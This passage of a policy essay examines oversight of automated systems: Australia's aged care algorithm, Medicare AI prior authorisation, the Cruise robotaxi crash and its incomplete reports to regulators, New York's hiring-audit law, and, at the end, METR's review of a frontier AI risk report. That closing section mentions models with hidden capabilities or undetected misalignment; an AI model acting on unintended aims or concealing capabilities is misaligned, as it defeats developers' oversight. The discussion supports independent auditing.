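On 2 July the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, with support from the conservative Coalition, the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock. The bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believed the IAT had underestimated a person's needs or priority. Assessors could raise a result but not lower it, which protects applicants from a harsh assessor but does nothing to contain costs. Notices would have to explain how the tool was used, and people assessed since November 2025 could seek reassessment (HelloCare, 2026).

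The bill then needed approval from the House of Representatives, where the governing Labor Party, which had opposed it in the Senate, has a large majority. The organiser of a petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, accuses the government of blocking the bill there. It had not become law by late November, when a Senate committee was still asking for legislation that would do the same thing.

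On the day of the Senate vote, Rae offered an alternative that would let assessment organisations refer a case to the head of the department if the IAT had failed to capture a person's needs. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) describes the offer as a concession under pressure. Later that month, the Inspector-General judged that it fell well short of an override and asked the government to give clinical assessors one by the end of 2026.

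In a report released on 26 October, the Ombudsman concluded that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Assessors had no legal authority to replace a result they considered clinically inappropriate, and public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results. The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with either of the Robodebt recommendations, though it could hardly have met the second alone, since the royal commission had addressed it to the government as a whole. Both the tool and the law, the Ombudsman added, had changed since the department ran its trials and consultations.

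As EconoTimes reports, the Ombudsman did not check whether the results were clinically sound or work out how many people had received a wrong one. The findings are strong evidence that applicants lack an explanation and an adequate remedy, but they do not settle the dispute about underestimated needs. The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to its narrower plan. The Ombudsman's criticism can embarrass the government, but its recommendations are not binding.

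In late November the Senate committee examining Support at Home published an interim report. The committee recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithm, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) reports that the committee wanted immediate legislation and blamed flawed scoring for severe delays and higher costs. Government senators are a minority on committees of this type, so the committee's conclusion is less surprising than the Ombudsman's.

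The government expects its own review route, for exceptional circumstances, to open in January 2027. A central team could treat similar cases alike, which would preserve much of the consistency the government values, and could record which kinds of cases the algorithm gets wrong. But a route limited to exceptional cases is poorly suited to the most serious criticism, that the algorithm underestimates dementia. Dementia is common among people who need aged care, so if the criticism is right, the affected cases will be ordinary ones. Applicants also depend on the assessment organisation to refer their cases, and will have to wait while the department considers them.

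An independent review of the funding and priority mechanisms is due to report in the first half of 2027. It could answer more questions than previous inquiries have if it compares the algorithm's results with independent clinical assessments.

### Human review of refusals in American Medicare

Two months after Australia's change, the United States began a pilot that keeps a clinician involved in the decision. Medicare, the federal health insurance for people aged 65 and over, has traditionally paid for most treatment without approving it first. In January 2026 it introduced prior authorisation for a short list of treatments in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. These include implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds, which the government considers prone to waste or fraud. Private companies use AI to check whether each request meets Medicare's existing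 criteria.

The pilot's rules allow software to help with the review, but a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse, where a mistake could deprive someone of care. Doctors can resubmit a failed request as often as they like, and they and their patients keep the usual right to appeal if Medicare refuses the claim.

The clinicians are less independent than this suggests. Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they avert, so the clinicians checking the software work for businesses that can profit from refusals. Boeing's authorised representatives had a similar conflict when they judged their employer's designs for the regulator. Medicare adjusts the payments for the quality of the companies' work, which may help. But a clinician can still satisfy the rule by glancing at each recommended refusal and approving it. Figures on how often clinicians reject the software's recommendations,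 and how long they spend on each case, would help show whether they are actually reviewing the cases.

Australia could not copy the American rule directly, because the IAT rarely denies care entirely. It assigns applicants one of eight budgets, and all but the highest provide less than the maximum. Requiring a second clinician to approve every result below the highest level would therefore mean reviewing almost everyone. But in Australia a trained assessor already speaks to every applicant, often at home, whereas the American reviewers work from medical records. A delegate could review only the results the assessor objects to, with the power to change them and a duty to publish how often this happens.

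## Driverless cars in San Francisco and the permit system

A driverless car's software has full control authority because it steers, accelerates and stops on public streets with nobody at the wheel. Nobody can revise its decision to brake or keep going afterward, whereas an official can revise an older Australian's care budget months later. California manages the risk with permits.

### Two permits and a disputed vote

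A company that wants to run robotaxis (driverless taxis) in California needs approval from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) judges whether the cars are safe enough for public roads. It issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial service. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry the public and charge fares. CPUC (2023) explained that a company must get the DMV permit first and, for driverless service, must also submit a plan for protecting passengers.

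Expanding a service also requires both approvals. In November 2025 the DMV approved a larger territory for Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo then requested the CPUC's approval in *Advice Letter 0004*. The CPUC granted it in August 2026, according to Sinkewicz (2026) in *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*.

The CPUC's most disputed decision came on 10 August 2023, when it voted 3–1 to let Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023) notes that both companies could already give such rides free. Fares gave them a reason to add cars, though the vote put no new kind of vehicle on the street. According to Axios' *Robotaxis can now charge for 24/7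 rides in San Francisco* (2023), Waymo was running 250 cars in the city, and Cruise was running 300 at night and 100 by day.

San Francisco's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, had told the commission that robotaxis had interfered with her crews 55 times that year. Six days after the vote, the City Attorney, David Chiu, asked the commission to suspend its decision. Wind Newspaper's *Full autonomous ride hailing services coming to San Francisco* reports his complaint that the approval set no limits on the area, hours or number of cars. Disability advocates had supported Waymo's application because they expected driverless cars to give them more independence than ride-hailing services with human drivers.

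The commission had little evidence. John Reynolds, a commissioner and former Cruise lawyer, voted in favour but conceded that "we do not yet have the data" to compare the cars with human drivers. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck and a passenger was hurt. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) recounts that the DMV then asked Cruise to scale back its operations. Cruise agreed to halve its fleet.

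### The crash of 2 October 2023

Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructs the crash from two reports Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. At about 9:30 p.m. a Cruise car with no passengers and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. Both cars set off when the light turned green, and a woman began to cross at the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

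1. At −7.9 seconds she stepped into the crosswalk. The software predicted that she would clear the car's lane in time, so the car kept accelerating, from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, while she was in it.
2. She stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. By −4.8 seconds the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it did not consider that the two might collide with each other.
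3. At −2.9 seconds the Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph. The Cruise car's camera recorded the collision. Its software then tracked her only intermittently, and the car gently sped up again.
4. At −0.78 seconds she landed in the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead. Immediate braking would have avoided her, but the software sent the brake command half a second later, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph.
5. The software classified the impact as coming from the side. The left front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact.
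6. About a twentieth of a second later, the car started to pull over with her underneath.
7. A wheel began to spin because her body was resisting the car's movement. The software treated the wheel slip as a fault and brought the car to a halt 8.8 seconds after the impact. It had dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, and without the wheel slip might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Cruise had designed the car to pull over after many types of collision because a stationary car in a traffic lane is also a hazard. Engineers call the intended end state a "minimal risk condition". After a frontal impact with a pedestrian, however, the car should have stayed where it was. In its summary of the two reports, Cruise adds that a mapping error contributed, because the software failed to recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move over.

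The company described the first impact as unavoidable. That is fair for a human driver, who could hardly have braked within a fraction of a second, but Exponent's own figures show that a computer could have. The second movement fails even the human standard, since Exponent accepted that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and stopped to investigate.

Remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already moving by then, and they were too late to help. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them, and that Cruise had removed its safety drivers too early. A safety driver would have had a good chance of preventing the dragging, though not a certain one, since an Uber test car with a safety driver aboard killed a pedestrian in 2018.

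### What Cruise told regulators

The remote assistants had seen and heard much of what happened, but Cruise's incident team first classified the crash as a minor collision. By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees, including the chief executive, knew that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise spent that day briefing officials and journalists.

City officials saw the full video and discussed the dragging. Journalists saw a version that ended at the moment of impact. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage shown to the department ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the further movement from another government agency, asked for the full video, and received it on 13 October. A CPUC official declared in a CPUC filing that they requested information on 5 October and received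 the video on 19 October, and that Cruise never offered it unprompted.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, held a video call with Cruise on 3 October, but technical trouble kept the part of the video showing the dragging from playing. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that day. The written report sent with it left out the dragging, although the form asked for "post-crash details". A second report, ten days after the crash, did not correct the omission.

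Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators in the briefings. The firm found that Cruise's staff had meant to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", but poor internet connections interfered and nobody described the dragging aloud. This conclusion deserves some caution because, as the law professor Smith (2024) notes, the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and, as Koopman adds, it did not interview DMV staff. Cruise later admitted to a federal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. That charge concerned the written report, so it doesn't directly contradict the finding about the briefings, but it makes an innocent explanation of Cruise's overall conduct harder to accept.

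### Suspension, penalties and the end of Cruise's service

Cruise kept its fleet running after the crash, which its chief executive called an "extremely rare event". The DMV suspended the company's permits for driverless testing and commercial service on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives as the main grounds that the cars were unsafe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with safety drivers. Two days after the suspension, it paused driverless operations nationwide.

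The later fines were small. Claims Journal (2024) reported that the CPUC fined Cruise the maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days the company withheld information. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million and required regular reports and quarterly meetings, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash*. Federal prosecutors fined it another $500,000 and deferred the criminal case for three years on condition that Cruise reform its compliance.

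These penalties total about $2.1 million, while GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. Losing the permits did Cruise far more harm. Its chief executive resigned, other leaders left and the company cut 24% of its workforce. Cruise never resumed driverless service, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxis, citing the cost of building the business and growing competition.

### Reporting, data and the power to suspend

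A permit lets a regulator approve cars before knowing everything about them, provided it learns from their performance and steps in if necessary. In the Cruise case, the DMV stepped in quickly once it knew the facts. Getting those facts was the weak point, because Cruise controlled the evidence and stood to lose its permit.

Oversight by a second agency did not solve the problem of incomplete reports. According to a CPUC filing, companies already had to send the CPUC every report they were required to give the DMV, so anything left out of a DMV report was also missing from the CPUC's copy. The car's side camera had recorded the woman's legs throughout the dragging. If companies had to hand over raw video and sensor records after any injury, the agencies would depend less on how a company described the event, though they would need engineers who could interpret the records.

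NHTSA has collected crash reports nationwide since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The original order covered both automated driving systems and driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person supervises, if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and ten days to update the report. Two such reports, along with two public accounts of other encounters, led NHTSA to investigate how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians.

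In June 2025 NHTSA relaxed the order, giving companies five days to report a serious crash. They no longer had to report minor crashes of automated vehicles with damage under $1,000, or driver-assistance crashes whose only serious consequence was a towed vehicle. The longer deadline is defensible, because a first-day report may be based on confused information. But Cruise's staff knew about the dragging before they filed their first-day report and omitted it both then and ten days later, so more time would not have led them to disclose it. The narrower scope is a greater loss for driver assistance, where a towed car may be the only sign of a dangerous fault.

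### Recalls by software update

American law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to issue a recall, even if the remedy is a software download. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 copies of its driving system. The company said the updated software would have kept the car still on 2 October, and estimated that the old version could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles.

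A software update can reach a whole fleet within days, whereas owners may never take an ordinary car to a garage for a repair, but it is hard to know whether the update works. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because they could illegally drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo had already updated the software in November. The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded about 20 violations that school year, some of them after Waymo had told the district about earlier fixes, and the cars passed more buses after the recall.

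Waymo's cars had similar problems with construction zones. In April 2026 its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp, according to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026). Waymo stopped freeway rides in May and filed a recall in June. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts the June recall as the fleet's sixth, after one in May for driving into floodwater. The cars returned to freeways that summer, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. On 5 November three of them entered a closed section of Highway 101 near San Francisco.

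NHTSA does not test new software before the cars run it, so a software recall is better evidence that a company has found a fault than that it has fixed it. A stronger system would require the company to show, before release, how it tested the fix, and to report every recurrence afterward.

### Safety cases and California's new rules

Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, a voluntary standard that the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020. A developer following it writes a safety case, an argument with evidence for each claim, instead of meeting a pass mark. The argument must address the hazards and questions listed in the standard. The standard also calls for independent assessment and requires the developer to keep checking the claims once the vehicle is in service.

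Cruise might have claimed, for example, that its cars never move after a collision until they have located everyone nearby. It would have had to show that this held even for a person under the car, where the laser sensors had a poor view. It could have gathered evidence by staging collisions with dummies. Once the cars were in service, Cruise would have counted every time one moved after an impact before a remote assistant had looked at the scene, and a single case would have shown that the claim was false.

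Writing a safety case forces engineers to state assumptions they might otherwise leave unexamined. It can also lead them to argue for the conclusion their employer wants. Leveson, the engineer who investigated the Therac-25, has criticised safety cases because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. An independent assessor helps only if the company cannot replace them with someone more likely to approve the system.

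California now requires a safety case covering hardware, software and operations. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the rules on 28 April, with some provisions taking effect later. They address several of the earlier complaints:

| Earlier problem | New rule |
|---|---|
| The DMV relied on limited information from companies | Companies report miles driven, system failures, immobilised cars and hard braking, as well as more collisions |
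| Police had no driver to cite for a traffic violation | Police can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer |
| Cars obstructed emergency crews | Companies answer first responders within 30 seconds and direct cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes |
| The DMV's main sanction was to suspend a permit | The DMV can restrict fleet size, location, speed or driving in certain weather |

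Companies must also complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they apply to run a commercial service with ordinary cars. That distance can expose common faults but not rare ones, which the safety case has to cover. If Cruise's fault caused a dangerous collision once every 10 million miles, the chance of one occurring in 100,000 miles of testing would be about 1%.

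The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November 2026. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the department cited repeated entries into construction zones and a Waymo car's attempt to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. The ban covers both commercial service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo may still test on freeways with a specialist in the car, and rides on other streets continue. Before its driverless cars can return to freeways, Waymo must prove that they can handle construction zones and emergency scenes.

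Waymo said the Highway 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions. The DMV still acted six days later, based on the cars' behaviour. This is an improvement on 2023, when the state waited for a serious injury. A partial ban also does less harm to passengers and the company than a full suspension, so the regulator has less reason to hesitate.

### How many miles prove safety?

Kalra and Paddock (2016), two researchers at the RAND Corporation, asked in *Driving to Safety* how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they kill no more people than human drivers do. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same 3/*T* rule that limits software testing, the distance without a death would have to be:

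3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred driverless cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. If they did so without a death, one could say with 95% confidence that their true death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. The test is harsh, because cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of passing it. Measuring driverless cars' death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

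Waymo had driven more than 170 million miles by June 2026. Even if no one had died, that distance would be enough to rule out only death rates above about 1.8 per 100 million miles, which is higher than the human rate. But people have died in crashes involving Waymo cars. In San Francisco in January 2025, for example, a speeding driver ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. The software did not cause that death, but a fair comparison has to count it because the human rate also includes deaths that a given driver did nothing to cause.

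Injuries are much more common, so the evidence on them is stronger. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter gives the company's latest figures, which show 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. Waymo compares its crashes per mile with police-reported crashes in the areas where it operates, and adjusts the human figures for unreported injuries. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who all worked for Waymo, used this approach in a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles. They found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions.

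The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims, which avoids relying on police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had two bodily injury claims, whereas human drivers would have had about 26. Chance alone would almost never produce a gap that wide. The average human drives an older car, but Waymo still had 90% fewer of these claims than people driving recent models.

Koopman and other independent critics object that the human average is a low standard because it includes drunk and exhausted drivers. A driverless car brings a larger benefit when it replaces a drunk driver than when it replaces a sober professional. Critics also point out that most of Waymo's miles come from city streets in mild climates. The company began public freeway rides only in November 2025, so its overall record is weak evidence about the driving that the DMV has banned.

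Crash counts also miss dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus without hitting a child. Waymo's figures are strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people than average human drivers do on the streets where the cars mostly operate. The figures don't establish the death rate, and a lower injury rate doesn't excuse a repeated violation.

Tesla's evidence is much more limited. It launched a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and began offering some rides without one in January 2026. Tesla had NHTSA withhold the written descriptions in its 2025 crash reports on the service as confidential business information, while Waymo's descriptions were public. Outsiders therefore could not judge what Tesla's software had done. In August 2025, NHTSA began examining why Tesla had reported some crashes months late.

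Most Tesla data concern driver assistance, in which a person supervises the system. For years the company compared miles per crash with Autopilot against the average for all American vehicles. This comparison favored Autopilot because people use it mainly on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile. If everyone had one crash per million miles on freeways and four on other roads, a system that did 90% of its driving on freeways would average 1.3 crashes per million miles, and ordinary drivers who did 30% of theirs there would average 3.1. The system would look 58% safer even though it was no safer on either kind of road. Since November 2025 Tesla has published separate figures for highways and other roads, which helps, but they still measure the combined performance of the driver and the system. NHTSA has linked at least 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse of Autopilot by inattentive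 drivers.

### A company that answers for the driving

California sends notices of noncompliance to the manufacturer, but Britain goes further in deciding who is responsible. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without human monitoring. The safety principles used in that test must aim for at least the standard of "careful and competent human drivers", which is more demanding than the human average that Waymo uses.

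Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, that is responsible for how it drives. A person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, though they are still responsible for matters such as insurance. The regulator can fine the company or withdraw its authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false information is a crime, and senior managers can be personally liable. The penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

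If the Act had applied to Cruise, the managers who approved the omissions in its report would have faced legal risk. The standard for judging the dragging would have been a careful driver, who would not have moved the car. But most of these advantages have yet to take effect. The Act became law in May 2024, and the government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, after secondary legislation and the final safety principles. It brought forward the part on passenger permits so that companies could start pilot services from spring 2026.

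### Local consent and the cost of delay

British permits for taxi-like services need the local licensing authority's consent. In San Francisco, the city could speak at hearings and file motions, but the state made the decisions. The city had asked the CPUC to make companies meet safety requirements before they expanded, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). A state bill to give cities more control failed in 2024.

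Cities have a good claim to be heard, because their residents bear the risk and their fire crews have to work around stalled cars. The fire department's complaints in 2023 were also early evidence of how the cars behaved in unusual situations. A city veto is harder to justify, because dozens of cities with different rules could make a regional service unworkable, and a council could protect existing taxi businesses by blocking cars that disabled residents want. California's emergency zones are a sensible compromise because they give local officials control at the scene of an incident, where they know most. The state could also require the CPUC to answer a city's safety evidence in writing before approving a larger fleet.

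Supporters of rapid expansion reply that delay also leads to deaths, since more than 40,000 people die on American roads each year. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of RAND used a model to compare allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are far safer. Allowing them earlier saved more lives in most scenarios, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades, because many more people would travel in the safer cars in the meantime.

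The argument against restricting driverless cars assumes they are already safer than human drivers, and Waymo's record supports this for injuries on city streets. The argument is much weaker against a temporary restriction on a small fleet. At the human rate, 170 million miles of driving would involve about two deaths. Even if Waymo's cars had prevented both, keeping the whole fleet off the road for all those miles would have led to about two more deaths, plus a larger number of injuries. Suspending freeway rides for a few months would do far less harm. The large losses in the RAND model come from delaying widespread adoption by years, and a company can cause that kind of delay by concealing a crash, as Cruise did to its own service.

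## New York City's compulsory audit law and audits of frontier AI

Cruise's regulators depended on the company's own account of its crash. Outside audits are meant to reduce that kind of dependence. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required them for software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. The law is relevant here because it is one of the few that make audits of algorithms compulsory, and researchers have measured how many companies comply. Hiring software is not safety-critical, though, because a wrong rejection can deprive someone of a job but does not injure them or deny them care.

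### What employers must publish

An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must hire an independent auditor every year and post the results on its website. It must also tell applicants that it uses the tool, but it does not have to offer them another way to apply unless another law requires it, for instance for applicants with a disability. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces these requirements.

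The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool advances 30% of women and 50% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

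American discrimination regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 suggests a hiring practice needs investigation. Local Law 144 sets no such threshold, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

### What the ratio leaves out

The audit does not have to show that the tool predicts anything. Software that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.0, given enough applicants. A good ratio can also hide very unequal treatment, as in this invented example:

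| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 40 | 40 |
| Applicants selected | 30 | 30 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 30 | 12 |

The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, but a qualified man has a 75% chance of selection and a qualified woman only 30%. Among women, the tool selects no better than chance. An auditor could find this only by checking the tool's choices against some measure of who was qualified, much as the outside tests of Epic's sepsis alarm compared its scores with patients' outcomes.

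The law also leaves out age and disability, and auditors may omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), a study of the law's first months, found that auditors had omitted 20% of the impact ratios for this reason, most of them for indigenous groups.

The omission has a statistical reason. Suppose a tool has a 30% chance of selecting each applicant, regardless of sex, and 50 men and 50 women apply. Chance alone would push the ratio below 0.8 more than 40% of the time. But an audit that leaves out small groups doesn't measure how the tool treats some of the people the audit was supposed to protect.

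### How many employers complied

Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits as a job applicant would. In October and November 2023, the students searched 391 employers' websites, spending up to 30 minutes on each.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
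| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

These figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have emailed their notices or posted audits that were too hard for the students to find. The sample also consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell University graduates. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city but still used them elsewhere, so the law did change some behaviour.

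Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet in *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), auditors said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below that line. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. This is what one would expect if employers hid bad results, but it does not prove that they did.

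More audits have appeared since. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 of them up to early November 2024. That is still few for a city with so many employers. The city keeps no central register, so the audits were hard to count.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of potential non-compliance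 across 32 companies, where the department had found one.

### Why the law produced so few audits

The law lets employers decide whether it applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer can therefore avoid the audit by saying that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, while another company using the same software has to comply because it describes its hiring process differently. Research on automation bias gives good reason to think that a score influences recruiters even when company policy gives it little weight.

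Employers also have a financial reason to avoid publishing their audit results. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation, so a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year. A published impact ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win a much larger discrimination case. A company's lawyers may reasonably conclude that breaking the audit law is the smaller risk.

The employer also chooses and pays the auditor. The law bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer or the result, but an auditor who interprets the rules strictly may still lose the client to one who doesn't. The employer usually leases the tool from a vendor the city has no authority over, so neither the employer nor the auditor can examine the model or its training data.

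Finally, the department waits for complaints before enforcing the law. Applicants can hardly complain about software they don't know about, and the employers most likely to break the law are those that don't disclose their use of the software. When Wright and colleagues published their study, they knew of no complaints. An inspector who could choose employers at random and demand their hiring records would not have to wait for a complaint. The Comptroller's 13 recommendations encourage the department to look for violations itself.

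### A proposal for safety-critical systems

In 2021 Gregory Falco, Ben Shneiderman and colleagues from six countries proposed independent audits for AI systems that can endanger the public. Their paper, *Governing AI safety through independent audits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and University of Maryland's *Making AI safe with independent audits* summarises it. The plan has three parts:

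1. Before a system goes into use, assessors identify and record the ways it could endanger the public.
2. While it runs, the system keeps an audit trail, a detailed record of its operation that investigators can use after a failure, as they use an aircraft's flight recorder.
3. Outsiders enforce safety requirements suited to each place and setting where the system operates.

Companies would repeat the assessments and audits every year, as they do with financial audits, and courts or government agencies could require them to. Falco and colleagues also want courts to clarify who is responsible when a system fails.

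The audit trail would correct a weakness in Local Law 144, which requires statistics about groups but no record of individual decisions. Earlier accidents also support it more strongly than the other parts, since investigators relied on such records after the 737 MAX crashes and the Cruise crash. But Cruise controlled its own records, and an audit trail protects the public only if someone outside the company has a right to read it.

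Falco and colleagues propose a large role for insurers in enforcement. An insurer could, for example, charge less to cover self-driving cars with a documented safety record. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, whereas an auditor paid by the client may lose business by being strict. Insurers can also put pressure on large companies without waiting for a new law.

This works best for frequent accidents. Cruise estimated that its faulty software would lead to one dangerous collision every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, the insurer of a fleet that drove 5 million miles a year would have a 61–95% chance of seeing none in a given year, so it could learn little about the danger from past claims. Insurers also care only about losses that someone can claim for, and an older Australian whose budget an algorithm sets too low is unlikely to cost any insurer anything.

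### The comparison with financial audits

Falco and colleagues modelled their plan on the audits that listed companies must undergo in the United States. Financial auditors are also paid by the companies they examine, so payment alone cannot explain why Local Law 144 works badly. Financial auditing has other protections that the hiring law lacks:

| | Audit of a listed American company | Audit under Local Law 144 |
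|---|---|---|
| Independence | The law stops auditors from selling clients many other services, and regulators inspect audit firms | Auditors may have no stake in the employer, but the city does not license or inspect them |
| Standards | Detailed rules govern both the accounts and the audit | The city defines the ratio but not a full procedure |
| Access | Auditors examine the company's books, and misleading them is illegal | Auditors often work from data that the employer or vendor supplies |
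| Liability | Investors can sue auditors over false reports | The law's fines fall on employers |

Even these protections sometimes fail. The auditor Arthur Andersen earned large consulting fees from Enron, an energy company, while approving accounts that hid its debts. Enron collapsed in 2001, and the next year Congress restricted the consulting services that auditors could sell to companies they audit.

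*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes adapting financial auditing to algorithms. Auditors would use published criteria, reach a clear finding on whether the system meets them, and disclose at least part of the result. They would also need standard training and accreditation. The proposal comes from people at BABL AI, a company that performs audits under Local Law 144. They know the work firsthand but would also benefit from a larger market for it.

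Auditors can test a system themselves or check its owner's tests. Lam and colleagues favour the second approach because it costs less and separates the people who run the tests from those who judge them, though they accept that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. The sepsis alarm is a strong argument for some direct testing of safety-critical software, since a reviewer who only checked Epic's calculations might have found nothing wrong.

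### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, are harder to audit because experts don't agree on what an auditor should measure. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates such models, has reviewed several reports in which the AI company Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, resembles a safety case. Its section on misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims. Among them are that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some other kinds of misalignment. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary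 on the 186-page report, the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

METR's review of that section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared on 20 October and relied solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither, and METR made only small changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

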